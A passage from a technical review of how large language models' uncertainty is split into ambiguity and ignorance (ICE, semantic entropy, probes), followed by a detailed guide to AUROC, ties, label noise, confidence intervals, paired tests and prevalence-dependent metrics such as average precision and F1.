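The split also doesn't depend on the usual formula for entropy. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* that any concave measure of uncertainty divides in the same way. A measure is concave if a mixture of distributions is always at least as uncertain as those distributions are on average. The difference between the two can't be negative, so it can serve as the disagreement term. For numerical answers, variance is one such measure, and it gives the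 familiar split into variance within groups and variance between them. Walha and colleagues use a measure that accounts for how similar answers are, so that "extremely high" and "somewhat high" needn't count as entirely different. Their example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about teams or players. If the model always answers the Yankees for the first reading and Yogi Berra for the second, all of its uncertainty is aleatoric.

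### When ICE measures something else

ICE's first term measures ambiguity only if the clarifications are good. Tang and colleagues give three conditions for clarifications: each should have a single answer, that answer should be a valid answer to the original question, and two clarifications with the same answer should count as equivalent.

If a clarification leaves some ambiguity, the remaining spread is counted in the epistemic term and the ambiguity score is too low. Breaking the second condition makes the score too high. For example, "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer, but it doesn't answer the question about the snake. Clarifications that changed the subject like this would make any question look ambiguous.

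The third condition matters because ICE weights readings by how often the clarification model produces them. Suppose four of five clarifications specify the 1967 film in different words and one specifies the 2016 film. Even if the model answers each clarified question correctly, the pooled answers split 80 to 20, and the mutual information is 0.50 nats instead of the 0.69 that an even split would give. These weights may not match how often askers intend each reading.

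ICE also assumes that clarifications change the answers only by settling how the question is read. A model that hasn't learned the target of sotorasib might be more likely to answer G12C when the clarification mentions lung cancer and G12D when it mentions another cancer, although the drug is the same. ICE would count this change as ambiguity. Hou and colleagues expect the clarifications to be empty for a clear question, which would prevent the error, but only if the clarification model recognises that the question is clear.

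Small samples cause a similar error. Ten draws from an even split often come out 6–4 or 7–3, so the estimated entropy under each clarification tends to be too low. The pooled entropy is nearly right because it uses many more draws. Subtracting the average entropy under the clarifications from the pooled entropy therefore tends to give positive mutual information even when the clarifications make no difference. With ten clarifications and ten answers to each, the estimate would average about 0.05 nats for a model guessing evenly between two answers. For a model guessing evenly among six, it would average about 0.27, not far below the 0.37 of the ambiguous question in the table. This error alone makes ICE partly a measure of ignorance unless the tester corrects for it or draws larger samples.

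The second term measures epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. The question "Name one princess in *Frozen*" needs no clarification, so if a model alternates between Anna and Elsa, all its uncertainty falls in the second term. ICE would then attribute the uncertainty to a lack of knowledge, even though the model knows both answers. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this term diverges from the traditional meaning of epistemic uncertainty, and they concentrate on the first. This matters little for the ranking test, because ICE correctly gives the *Frozen* question a low ambiguity score, and in Hou and colleagues' tests the first term separated ambiguous questions from clear ones better than semantic entropy did.

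### What the answers alone can't reveal

Scores computed from a model's answers to the plain question face a limit that no cleverer formula will remove. Tomov and colleagues prove it for epistemic uncertainty, and the same argument covers the aleatoric kind. Their proof starts from a definition. Let p be the model's distribution over answers, grouped by meaning, and p* the true distribution. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits exactly:

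−Σ p*(y) ln p(y) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

The aleatoric part of the total uncertainty is H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution. The epistemic part is KL(p*‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as the two differ more. The total differs from semantic entropy, H(p), which depends only on the model's distribution.

Any p over at least two answers, say 0.6 and 0.4, is compatible with two possible worlds. In the first, p* equals p, so the model's epistemic uncertainty is zero. In the second, the answer with probability 0.4 is the only correct one, and the epistemic uncertainty is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. With K possible answers, the least likely one has a probability of at most 1/K, so if it is the only correct answer, the epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K. A score computed from p has the same value in both worlds,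 so it can't be used to distinguish a model that is exactly right from one that is badly wrong. The aleatoric uncertainty also differs, at 0.67 nats in the first world and zero in the second.

One of the argument's three premises is the definition, which assumes that each question has a true distribution of answers. It isn't obvious what that distribution would be for the diabetes question. A natural choice for the Georgia question is the share of askers who mean each place, though nobody has counted them. Tomov and colleagues also assume that a model of the same type could in principle match p*, so the whole gap counts as something the model could learn.

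Another premise is that the score depends on p alone, as semantic entropy, disagreement with the most common answer and the number of distinct answers all do. Drawing a thousand answers instead of ten doesn't help, since a larger sample only gives a better estimate of p.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that p* could be anything, and Tomov and colleagues show how much changes without it. If every question has exactly one correct answer, epistemic uncertainty is just −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. A 6–4 split between two answers then means an epistemic uncertainty of at least −ln 0.6, or 0.51, even if the favourite is right. High entropy therefore reliably indicates ignorance, which explains why semantic entropy does well on quiz questions with single answers. If instead every question had two equally good answers, the same split would mean an epistemic uncertainty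 of only 0.02, and a model that always gave one answer would be furthest from the truth. The same entropy can therefore indicate high or low epistemic uncertainty depending on how ambiguous the questions are, which is what the ranking test is meant to determine.

The result concerns the worst case for a single question, so it doesn't imply that entropy gets an AUROC of 0.5 on a whole test set. In the first table, total uncertainty got 0.875. But if the model had lacked the facts for every clear question and known them for every ambiguous one, every entropy would have been 0.69 and the AUROC would have been 0.5. The AUROC of a total-uncertainty score therefore depends as much on which clear questions the tester included as on the score itself.

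### Clarifications, internal states and pairs of answers

The proof doesn't apply to ICE because ICE breaks the second premise. It uses the answers to several clarified versions of a question, and the *Jungle Book* and sotorasib questions have the same pooled answer distribution but different distributions after clarification. The extra information comes from the clarification model, so how well ICE distinguishes such questions depends on the quality of the clarifications. Good clarifications also weaken the third premise, because each clarified question then has one correct answer, and under Tomov and colleagues' bounds, high entropy on such questions is a sign of ignorance.

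ICE still can't detect confident errors. If a model always answers "Atlanta" for the state of Georgia and "Moscow" for the country, ICE correctly reports high ambiguity but incorrectly reports no epistemic uncertainty. That is good enough for ranking questions by ambiguity, but not for deciding whether to trust the answer.

Asking a model directly whether a question is ambiguous also avoids this limitation, since its reply isn't a function of its answers to the original question. Scores computed from internal states avoid it too, because two questions can lead to the same distribution of answers through different activations, and a classifier trained on those activations could in principle tell the questions apart.

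The evidence is mixed on whether probes, small predictors that take a model's activations as input, can isolate epistemic uncertainty in practice. Tomov and colleagues trained linear and small neural-network probes to estimate it. The probes did much worse on questions with several correct answers than on questions with one, even when they only had to sort questions into high and low epistemic uncertainty. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Ahdritz and colleagues in which small probes separated inherently unanswerable questions from ones a larger model could answer. Neither result shows whether probes can detect ambiguity, which *Mind the Ambiguity* trains them to do.

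Johnson and colleagues change the training instead. A model that predicts heads with probability 0.5 may know that the coin is fair, or may be unable to tell a coin biased towards heads from one biased towards tails. One answer per question can't distinguish these cases. Their remedy is to train the model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see the first answer while it predicts the second. If seeing the first one improves the prediction, there was something the model didn't know. For an answer y, they measure the gap as

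p(y) × [p(y given that the first answer was y) − p(y)].

Suppose two experts independently answer the question about Georgia, each equally likely to have either place in mind. If one writes "Tbilisi", a well-trained model gains no information about the other's answer, so the bracket is zero. With sotorasib, both experts will name the same target. A model that gave G12C a probability of 0.6 should raise it to 1 after seeing one expert's answer, which makes the gap 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The gap therefore distinguishes the two questions, which semantic entropy could not do.

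The method needs training data with two independent answers to each question. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which applies the idea to numerical predictions, confirms that training on single answers yields only the total uncertainty. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a more general condition under which a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is provably right on average over all the inputs that get the same prediction. This limits its use for a ranking test, because the guarantee doesn't cover the order of questions within such a group. Pairs of answers also separate only ignorance from everything else. Experts asked to name a princess in *Frozen* would give different answers, as would experts asked about Georgia, so a tester would still need something like clarifications to pick out the ambiguous question.

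### Is ambiguity aleatoric at all?

Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, but a user can remove the ambiguity in the Georgia question with one word. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to ICE's labels for this reason. Hou and colleagues call the first term, I(Y; C), aleatoric and then propose to reduce it by asking the user for a clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would call uncertainty epistemic if any available experiment can reduce it, and asking the user is such an experiment. Their definition would relabel I(Y; C), the information one expects to gain from a clarification, as epistemic without changing its value.

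Kirchhof and colleagues think the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down once a model can ask questions. At any point, some uncertainty would remain however long the model reasoned about the conversation so far, which makes that uncertainty aleatoric. But the model could reduce it by asking a follow-up question, which makes it epistemic. It becomes aleatoric again when the model stops asking, and epistemic once more if it generates another useful question. Kirchhof and colleagues consider the objection that a follow-up question changes the input, so the uncertainty of the original input never fell, and they find both descriptions equally defensible. They cite an older argument from engineering that the two terms only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

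They also find that the definitions conflict even when no conversation is involved. Suppose a learner has worked out that a coin always lands on the same side, but not which side. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if that means disagreement among the remaining candidates, as in the ensemble equation, but close to its minimum if it means the number of candidates left.

A practical reason to keep some division is that, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* argues, ambiguity in a request calls for clarification, while ignorance of a fact calls for looking it up or deferring to someone else. An encyclopedia can't show which Georgia a user meant, and a user who asks about sotorasib presumably can't supply the answer. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two traditional labels convey a rough intention and remain useful in training, for instance in choosing which data to collect,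 but they want authors to define them exactly. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses finer categories, separating ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of drawing tokens. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) keeps the traditional pair but uses ICE's two terms only as "proxies".

For the ranking test, the objection is mostly about terminology. "Aleatoric" fits ambiguity if a model that "knew everything relevant" would have all the facts about the world but not the asker's intended meaning. A tester can avoid the argument by checking whether the score falls when the asker says which reading they meant, which would show that it measures ambiguity, or when the model looks up a fact, which would show that it measures ignorance.

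If a model knows about only one *Jungle Book* film, looking up who voiced the snake would reveal a second film and raise the model's uncertainty. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers the model can produce. A score computed from the model's answers can at best track model ambiguity, but AmbigQA's labels record world ambiguity. Tang and colleagues also tested existing scores, including ICE, against labels based on model ambiguity, and most performed close to chance. A score may therefore rank questions well by one kind of ambiguity but badly by the other.

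## AUROC: the chance that an ambiguous question outranks a clear one

AUROC, the usual summary of the ranking test, is the chance that a random ambiguous question scores above a random clear one, with ties counting half. If s₁ is the score of the ambiguous question and s₀ the score of the clear one, then

AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

### Counting pairs and measuring an area

Suppose a test set has four ambiguous questions, with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and four clear ones, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. Pairing each ambiguous question with each clear one gives 16 pairs.

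| Ambiguous question's score | Clear questions it outranks | Ties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The total is 12 points out of 16, so the AUROC is 0.75. For a large test set, it is quicker to rank all the scores from lowest to highest, giving tied questions the average of their ranks. Here the ambiguous questions have ranks 8, 7, 5 and 2, which sum to 22. Subtracting 10, the lowest possible sum for four questions, gives 12 again. Statisticians call this count the Mann–Whitney or Wilcoxon statistic.

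The name AUROC comes from a different way of calculating it, as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a graph that engineers first used to study radar signal detection. To draw the curve, a tester picks a cut-off, flags every question that scores at least that much, and records the share of ambiguous questions and the share of clear questions flagged. Repeating this with lower and lower cut-offs gives the points of the curve.

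| Cut-off | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The curve plots the share of ambiguous questions on the vertical axis against the share of clear ones on the horizontal axis. Its height is 0.5 between 0 and 25%, and 0.75 between 25% and 50%. Between 50% and 100% it rises in a straight line from 0.75 to 1, so its average height there is 0.875. The area under the curve is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.75.

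The two calculations agree because each clear question adds a strip to the graph. The strip's width is one divided by the number of clear questions, and its height is the share of ambiguous questions that outrank that clear question. Adding up the strips' areas therefore gives the share of pairs in the right order. Where scores tie, the curve slopes up and across, cutting the tied block in half, so each tie counts as half a point. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. For one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans on a five-point scale, both methods gave 0.893.

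### Ties

Uncertainty scores often tie. Ten answers can be grouped into only 42 different sets of group sizes, so discrete semantic entropy from ten samples can take at most 42 values. Many questions also share a score of zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that a question can score zero even when all its sampled answers are wrong.

Suppose a score is zero for half of the ambiguous questions and for 80% of the clear ones. Then 40% of the pairs are ties. The AUROC would be 0.70 if every ambiguous question with a score above zero outranked every clear question, and 0.60 if those ambiguous questions outranked only the clear questions at zero. The AUROC therefore depends much more on the share of zeros in each group than on the exact entropies of the other questions.

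Software that gave no points for ties would give the same score an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.50, which looks no better than chance. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, found this problem in the statistics program Stata. One Stata command reported an AUROC of 0.604 for a yes-or-no predictor, and another reported 0.364 for the same data because it counted ties as losses. The R packages, the Python library scikit-learn and the SAS program that Muschelli checked all gave half a point for each tie. Muschelli advises authors to state how they treat ties.

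When ties count as half a point, a yes-or-no predictor's AUROC is the average of the share of ambiguous questions it flags and the share of clear questions it doesn't flag. By this formula, GPT-4's yes-or-no judgements in Su and Cardie's experiment had an AUROC of roughly 0.53 to 0.59.

Drawing more answers breaks some ties. If a model gives a second answer 5% of the time, ten draws will miss it 60% of the time, and a hundred draws less than 1% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the entropy from a hundred samples as a stand-in for the true value when checking estimates from ten. Adding tiny random numbers to the scores also breaks ties, but leaves the AUROC the same on average and makes it noisier.

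### Values below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means that ambiguous questions tend to score lower than clear ones. Reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so 0.25 becomes 0.75. Sometimes the AUROC is below 0.5 only because the tester used a confidence score as an uncertainty score. For instance, the share of sampled answers that match the greedy answer measures confidence, so a tester has to subtract it from 1 to get an uncertainty score.

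A low value can also be genuine. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.26 on one task for mean token entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty over the tokens it writes. The labels were on answers, so the result isn't about ambiguity. On the other three tasks with the same model, the score's AUROC was 0.51, 0.55 and 0.59. Reversing the score would have raised the 0.26 to 0.74 but lowered the others to 0.49, 0.45 and 0.41. In a test of ambiguity, a score could also tend to rank clear questions above ambiguous ones, for example if the clear questions were much harder.

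The tester should therefore fix the direction before seeing the test labels, using either the score's definition or a separate set of labelled questions. Choosing whichever direction works better on the test set makes useless scores look useful. A score unrelated to ambiguity would then have an average AUROC of about 0.53 with 100 questions in each group, and about 0.57 with 20 in each. Software can make this choice without the user noticing. The R package pROC picks the direction from the data by default, and according to its *Frequently asked questions*, randomly shuffled data should give an AUROC above 0.5 on average unless the user sets the direction.

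### What AUROC ignores

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare semantic entropy with a probability or a count of distinct answers. Changing the 1.2 in the worked example to 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.75, as would converting every entropy from nats to bits. But a score that puts ambiguous questions barely above clear ones can get the same AUROC as one that separates them widely. A small change in the model or the prompt might change the order much more easily when the gap is narrow.

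A system that asks for clarification also needs a cut-off, which AUROC doesn't supply. Two scores with the same AUROC can be useful at quite different cut-offs. Suppose score A ranks half of the ambiguous questions above everything else and mixes the other half randomly among the clear ones. Score B ranks half of the clear questions below everything else and mixes the other half randomly among the ambiguous ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. With score A, a system could catch half of the ambiguous questions without flagging any clear ones, but with score B it would also have to flag about a quarter of the clear ones. Score B would be better if the system had to catch every ambiguous question, because it would then flag only half of the clear questions, compared with nearly all of them under score A.

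Real predictors can differ in this way. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, compared a clinical scale with a blood protein as predictors of poor recovery in 141 patients with a brain haemorrhage. They measured the area under only part of each curve. Where false alarms stayed below 10%, the two predictors had areas of 3.1% and 3.0% of the whole square, out of a possible 10%. Where they caught at least 90% of the bad outcomes, the areas were 4.3% and 1.4%. A partial area suits a designer who already knows how many needless questions users will put up with.

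AUROC also gives the same weight to mistakes anywhere in the ranking. In the worked example, the clear question at 0.7 ranks just above the ambiguous one at 0.5, and swapping them would add one point out of 16. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that correcting any such mistake between neighbours adds the same amount to AUROC, while average precision rises more for a correction near the top. They argue that equal weight is right when nobody knows how a score will be used. For a system that can ask only a few clarifying questions a day, mistakes near the top matter more.

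### Why group averages are a poor substitute

A score can average lower on ambiguous questions than on clear ones and still rank them better than chance. When Hou and colleagues used five sets of worked examples as an ensemble, its total uncertainty averaged 0.50 on clear AmbigQA questions and 0.41 on ambiguous ones, yet its AUROC was 0.55, slightly above chance.

For example, suppose every ambiguous question scores 0.41, while 55% of the clear questions score 0.30 and the other 45% score 0.74. The clear questions then have a higher average, about 0.50, but an ambiguous question outranks a clear one 55% of the time. The minority of high-scoring clear questions, perhaps ones the model finds hard, raises the average without changing the order of most pairs.

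A larger gap between average scores does not always mean a higher AUROC. On AmbigInst, semantic entropy averaged 0.07 for clear instructions and 0.50 for ambiguous ones, a gap of 0.43, and its AUROC was 0.66. On AmbigQA, ICE averaged 0.28 for clear questions and 0.67 for ambiguous ones, a smaller gap of 0.39, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.72.

### How wrong labels change the result

If annotators mislabel some questions, the observed AUROC differs from the true one, and the difference is easy to work out when the errors are unrelated to the score. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of questions labelled ambiguous that are really clear, and b the share of questions labelled clear that are really ambiguous. Four things can happen when a tester draws one question from each labelled group:

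- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the question labelled ambiguous ranks higher with probability A.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability ab, and the probability of the expected order is 1 − A.
- Both questions are really clear, with probability a(1 − b), and the order is a coin toss.
- Both are really ambiguous, with probability (1 − a)b, and the order is again a coin toss.

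Weighting each outcome by its probability and collecting terms gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove the same formula in a slightly different form in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Wrong labels shrink the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by a fixed factor. If 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, the factor is 0.7, so even a perfect uncertainty score reaches an AUROC of only 0.85.

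| True AUROC | 5% wrong in each group | 15% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The shares a and b depend on how many questions are really ambiguous, as well as on the annotator's error rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are really ambiguous and an annotator mislabels 10% of each kind. The annotator labels 90 of the ambiguous questions correctly but also labels 90 of the 900 clear ones ambiguous, so half of the questions labelled ambiguous are really clear. A perfect uncertainty score would then have an AUROC of about 0.74. If half of the questions were really ambiguous, the same error rates would give it an AUROC of 0.90. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the formula A(1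 − 2p) + p for labels flipped with probability p, which matches the one above when the two groups are equal in size.

The same formula applies to the earlier illustration of model-made TriviaQA labels, where about 54% of the flagged questions were really clear and about 8% of the unflagged ones were really underspecified. An uncertainty score that perfectly separated underspecified questions from clear ones would get an AUROC of only about 0.69 on those labels.

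AUROC can also be compared with agreement between annotators. If two annotators call the same share of questions ambiguous, using one's labels as a yes-or-no score to predict the other's gives an AUROC of 0.5 + κ/2. For Abg-CoQA, where kappa (κ) is 0.26, that is 0.63. An uncertainty score with that AUROC on the dataset would be about as good as a second person's judgement, though a graded score could in principle do better.

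After experts recheck a sample of the labels, a tester can use the same formula to estimate the true AUROC from the observed one. If the observed AUROC is 0.68 and 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, the true AUROC is about 0.76. The correction multiplies the AUROC's distance from 0.5 and any sampling error by the same factor, so it needs a fairly large test set.

### When the label errors follow the score

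The formula fails if annotators tend to mislabel the same questions that the score ranks wrongly. Score A, for example, puts half of the ambiguous questions on top and mixes the rest among the clear ones, so its true AUROC is 0.75. If annotators labelled exactly those mixed-in ambiguous questions clear, perhaps because both they and the model missed the second reading, the questions still labelled ambiguous would all be at the top, and the observed AUROC would be 1. The same number of errors spread at random would have given 0.67.

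In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found errors of this sort in tests that label answers. A common automatic grader, which compares an answer's words with those of a reference answer, tended to mark long answers as wrong. Sequence probability also tends to rate long answers as uncertain, so it looked better than it was. With graders of this kind, answer length alone was competitive with proper uncertainty scores, but it came last when a language model graded the answers.

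Labeling errors unrelated to the scores shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so in a large enough sample the better score still has the higher AUROC. But Ielanskyi and colleagues show that errors concentrated on particular questions can change which score does better. The number of errors alone is a poor guide to the possible damage. The formula in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) implies that ten random errors among 100 ambiguous and 100 clear questions would lower a true AUROC of 0.75 by about 0.025. If the errors instead fell on the five highest-ranked ambiguous questions and the five lowest-ranked clear ones, they could lower it by about 0.10.

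### How precise the estimate is

An AUROC from a test set is an estimate, and another sample of questions would give a somewhat different value. With 100 questions in each group there are 10,000 pairs, which sounds like plenty. If the pairs were independent, the standard error near chance would be only 0.005. But every question appears in 100 pairs, so one unusual question affects all of them. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error takes this into account. With n₁ ambiguous and n₀ clear questions, it is

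SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}.

Q₁ is the chance that two random ambiguous questions both outrank the same random clear one, and Q₂ is the chance that one random ambiguous question outranks two random clear ones. Hanley and McNeil found that the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) work well for scores with many different distributions.

At A = 0.5, both are ⅓. With 100 questions in each group, the expression under the root is (0.25 + 8.25 + 8.25)/10,000, and the standard error is 0.041. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 0.08, each way.

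| Questions in each group | 95% margin at AUROC 0.5 | 95% margin at AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.11 | ±0.10 |
| 100 | ±0.08 | ±0.07 |
| 200 | ±0.06 | ±0.05 |
| 500 | ±0.04 | ±0.03 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, so a set of 50 ambiguous and 950 clear questions gives an AUROC estimate only about as precise as a set with 100 of each.

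If about half of Hou and colleagues' 200 AmbigQA questions were ambiguous, the interval for semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.55 runs from 0.47 to 0.63, and the interval for ICE's 0.72 runs from about 0.65 to 0.79. Semantic entropy may therefore do no better than chance, or it may have a modest ability to detect ambiguity.

The formula is less reliable when the AUROC is close to 1 or the sample is tiny. For the eight questions in the worked example, it gives 0.75 ± 0.36, so the upper end is 1.11, above the maximum AUROC of 1. It also assumes the questions are independent, but AmbigInst's inputs are not, because many share an instruction.

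### Comparing two scores on the same questions

Suppose two scores have AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80 on the same 100 ambiguous and 100 clear questions. Their 95% intervals overlap heavily. If the AUROCs came from separate sets of questions, the difference of 0.05 would have a standard error of 0.047 and would be weak evidence that the second score is better.

But both scores were computed on the same questions, and a sample with unusually obvious ambiguities would probably have raised both AUROCs. Subtracting one AUROC from the other cancels this shared effect. If the correlation between the two estimates were 0.8, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.021, and its 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.09. A test that uses the pairing would then favour the second score, though the advantage might be very small.

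The paired bootstrap estimates this standard error by resampling. Robin and colleagues describe the version in pROC, which applied to ambiguity would go as follows:

1. Draw 100 questions from the ambiguous group and 100 from the clear group at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute both AUROCs on the drawn questions and take the difference.
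3. Repeat this 2,000 times and find the standard deviation of the differences.
4. Divide the original difference by that standard deviation. A result beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

Drawing separate samples for the two scores would lose the benefit of the pairing. When questions come in families, as in AmbigInst, the tester should draw whole families.

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988) give a test that needs no resampling in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It starts from each question's contribution to the AUROC. In the worked example, the four ambiguous questions outrank 100%, 100%, 75% and 25% of the clear ones, with ties counting half. The four clear questions rank below 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% of the ambiguous ones. Both lists average 0.75. Dividing each list's variance by the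 number of questions in it gives 0.031 and 0.008. The square root of their sum is the standard error, 0.20, which is close to the 0.18 from Hanley and McNeil's formula. To compare two uncertainty scores, the tester repeats the calculation on the difference between each question's two contributions. The method is faster than the bootstrap but, as Robin and colleagues note, can't handle partial areas. *SENECA* (2026) uses it to put a 95% interval around each AUROC it reports.

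In Hou and colleagues' results, ICE's AUROC on AmbigQA was 0.17 higher than semantic entropy's. That is about three standard errors, even ignoring that both methods scored the same questions. ICE's AUROC was 0.717 with clarifications from GPT-4 and 0.671 with clarifications from a fine-tuned Llama model. This difference is smaller than its unpaired standard error of about 0.05, so only a paired test on the individual questions could show whether it is more than chance.

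When a tester compares many scores, the best result will partly reflect luck. If ten unrelated scores carried no information about ambiguity, their highest AUROC on 100 ambiguous and 100 clear questions would average about 0.56. A tester can correct the significance threshold for the number of comparisons, or choose the best score on one set of questions and report its AUROC on another.

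## Class balance and the metrics that depend on it

AUROC, the chance that an ambiguous question outranks a clear one, doesn't depend on the proportion of ambiguous questions in a test set, but precision, F1, accuracy and average precision do. About half of AmbigQA's questions are ambiguous, compared with 11.5% of Abg-CoQA's. An uncertainty score that separated ambiguous from clear questions equally well in both datasets would therefore look much worse on Abg-CoQA by most of those four metrics.

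### Tripling the clear questions

Precision is the share of flagged questions that are ambiguous, and recall is the share of ambiguous questions that the tester flags. As the cut-off falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. Average precision summarises the whole trade-off:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ,

where k runs over the cut-offs from highest to lowest, and Rₖ and Pₖ are the recall and precision at each. Many papers call it AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

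In the earlier worked example, the ambiguous questions scored 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and the clear ones scored 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. Suppose that for each clear question, the tester adds two more clear questions with the same score, bringing the number of clear questions to twelve.

| Cut-off | Recall | Precision with 4 clear | Precision with 12 clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25% | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 2/2 | 2/2 |
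| 0.7 | 50% | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 3/5 | 3/9 |
| 0 | 100% | 4/8 | 4/16 |

Recall rises by 25 percentage points at each of the cut-offs 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The average precision is therefore 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5) = 0.81 with four clear questions and 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.69 with twelve. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because tripling the number of clear questions triples both the points and the number of pairs they are divided by.

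The chance level falls too, from 0.50 to 0.25. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give it as the prevalence, which here is the share of questions that are ambiguous. A score that gives every question the same value has an average precision equal to the prevalence. Random orderings do slightly better on average in small sets and much better in tiny ones. With four ambiguous and four clear questions and no ties, their mean average precision is 0.62. In the example, 0.69 is lower than 0.81 but further above its chance level. Neither the raw value nor the gap above chance can be compared across sets with different prevalences.

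How software joins the points of the curve can affect the result more than the prevalence does. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses the step-by-step sum above because straight lines between the points overestimate the area. The error is largest for scores with many ties, which are common in this field. For example, if a yes-or-no detector flags 60% of ambiguous questions and 30% of clear ones in a set where 10% are ambiguous, the step sum is 0.15. Straight lines, starting from the usual point of 100% precision at zero recall, give 0.41.

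### Precision, F1 and accuracy at one cut-off

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes precision in a form that shows where prevalence comes in. If a detector flags a share TPR of the ambiguous questions and a share FPR of the clear ones, and r is the number of ambiguous questions divided by the number of clear ones, then

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR/r).

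F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

F1 = 2 TPR / (TPR + FPR/r + 1).

TPR and FPR are each measured within one group, so they don't change when the mix of groups does. The detector that flags 60% of ambiguous and 30% of clear questions would get these results:

| Share ambiguous | Precision | F1 | F1 of flagging everything | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label |
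|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 69% | 90% |
| 25% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 67% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 65% | 50% |
| 75% | 86% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |

With the same detector, two out of three clarifying questions would be justified if 50% of the input questions were ambiguous, but fewer than one in five would be if 10% were.

Accuracy changes the least, but the accuracy of blind guessing changes a lot. When 10% of the questions are ambiguous, a detector that never flagged anything would be 21 points more accurate than this one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ambiguous questions flagged and the share of clear questions left unflagged. It is 65% in every row.

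F1 has the opposite problem. Flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence p, so its F1 is

2p / (1 + p).

Flagging every question as ambiguous gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the questions are ambiguous, slightly more than the detector gets. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that flagging everything is the best strategy for F1 when a score carries no information. Flagging a random share f of the questions gives an expected F1 of about 2fp/(f + p), where p is the share that are ambiguous, and this rises with f. When half the questions are ambiguous, flagging a random half gives only 0.50. A reported F1 therefore means little without the flag-everything value beside it.

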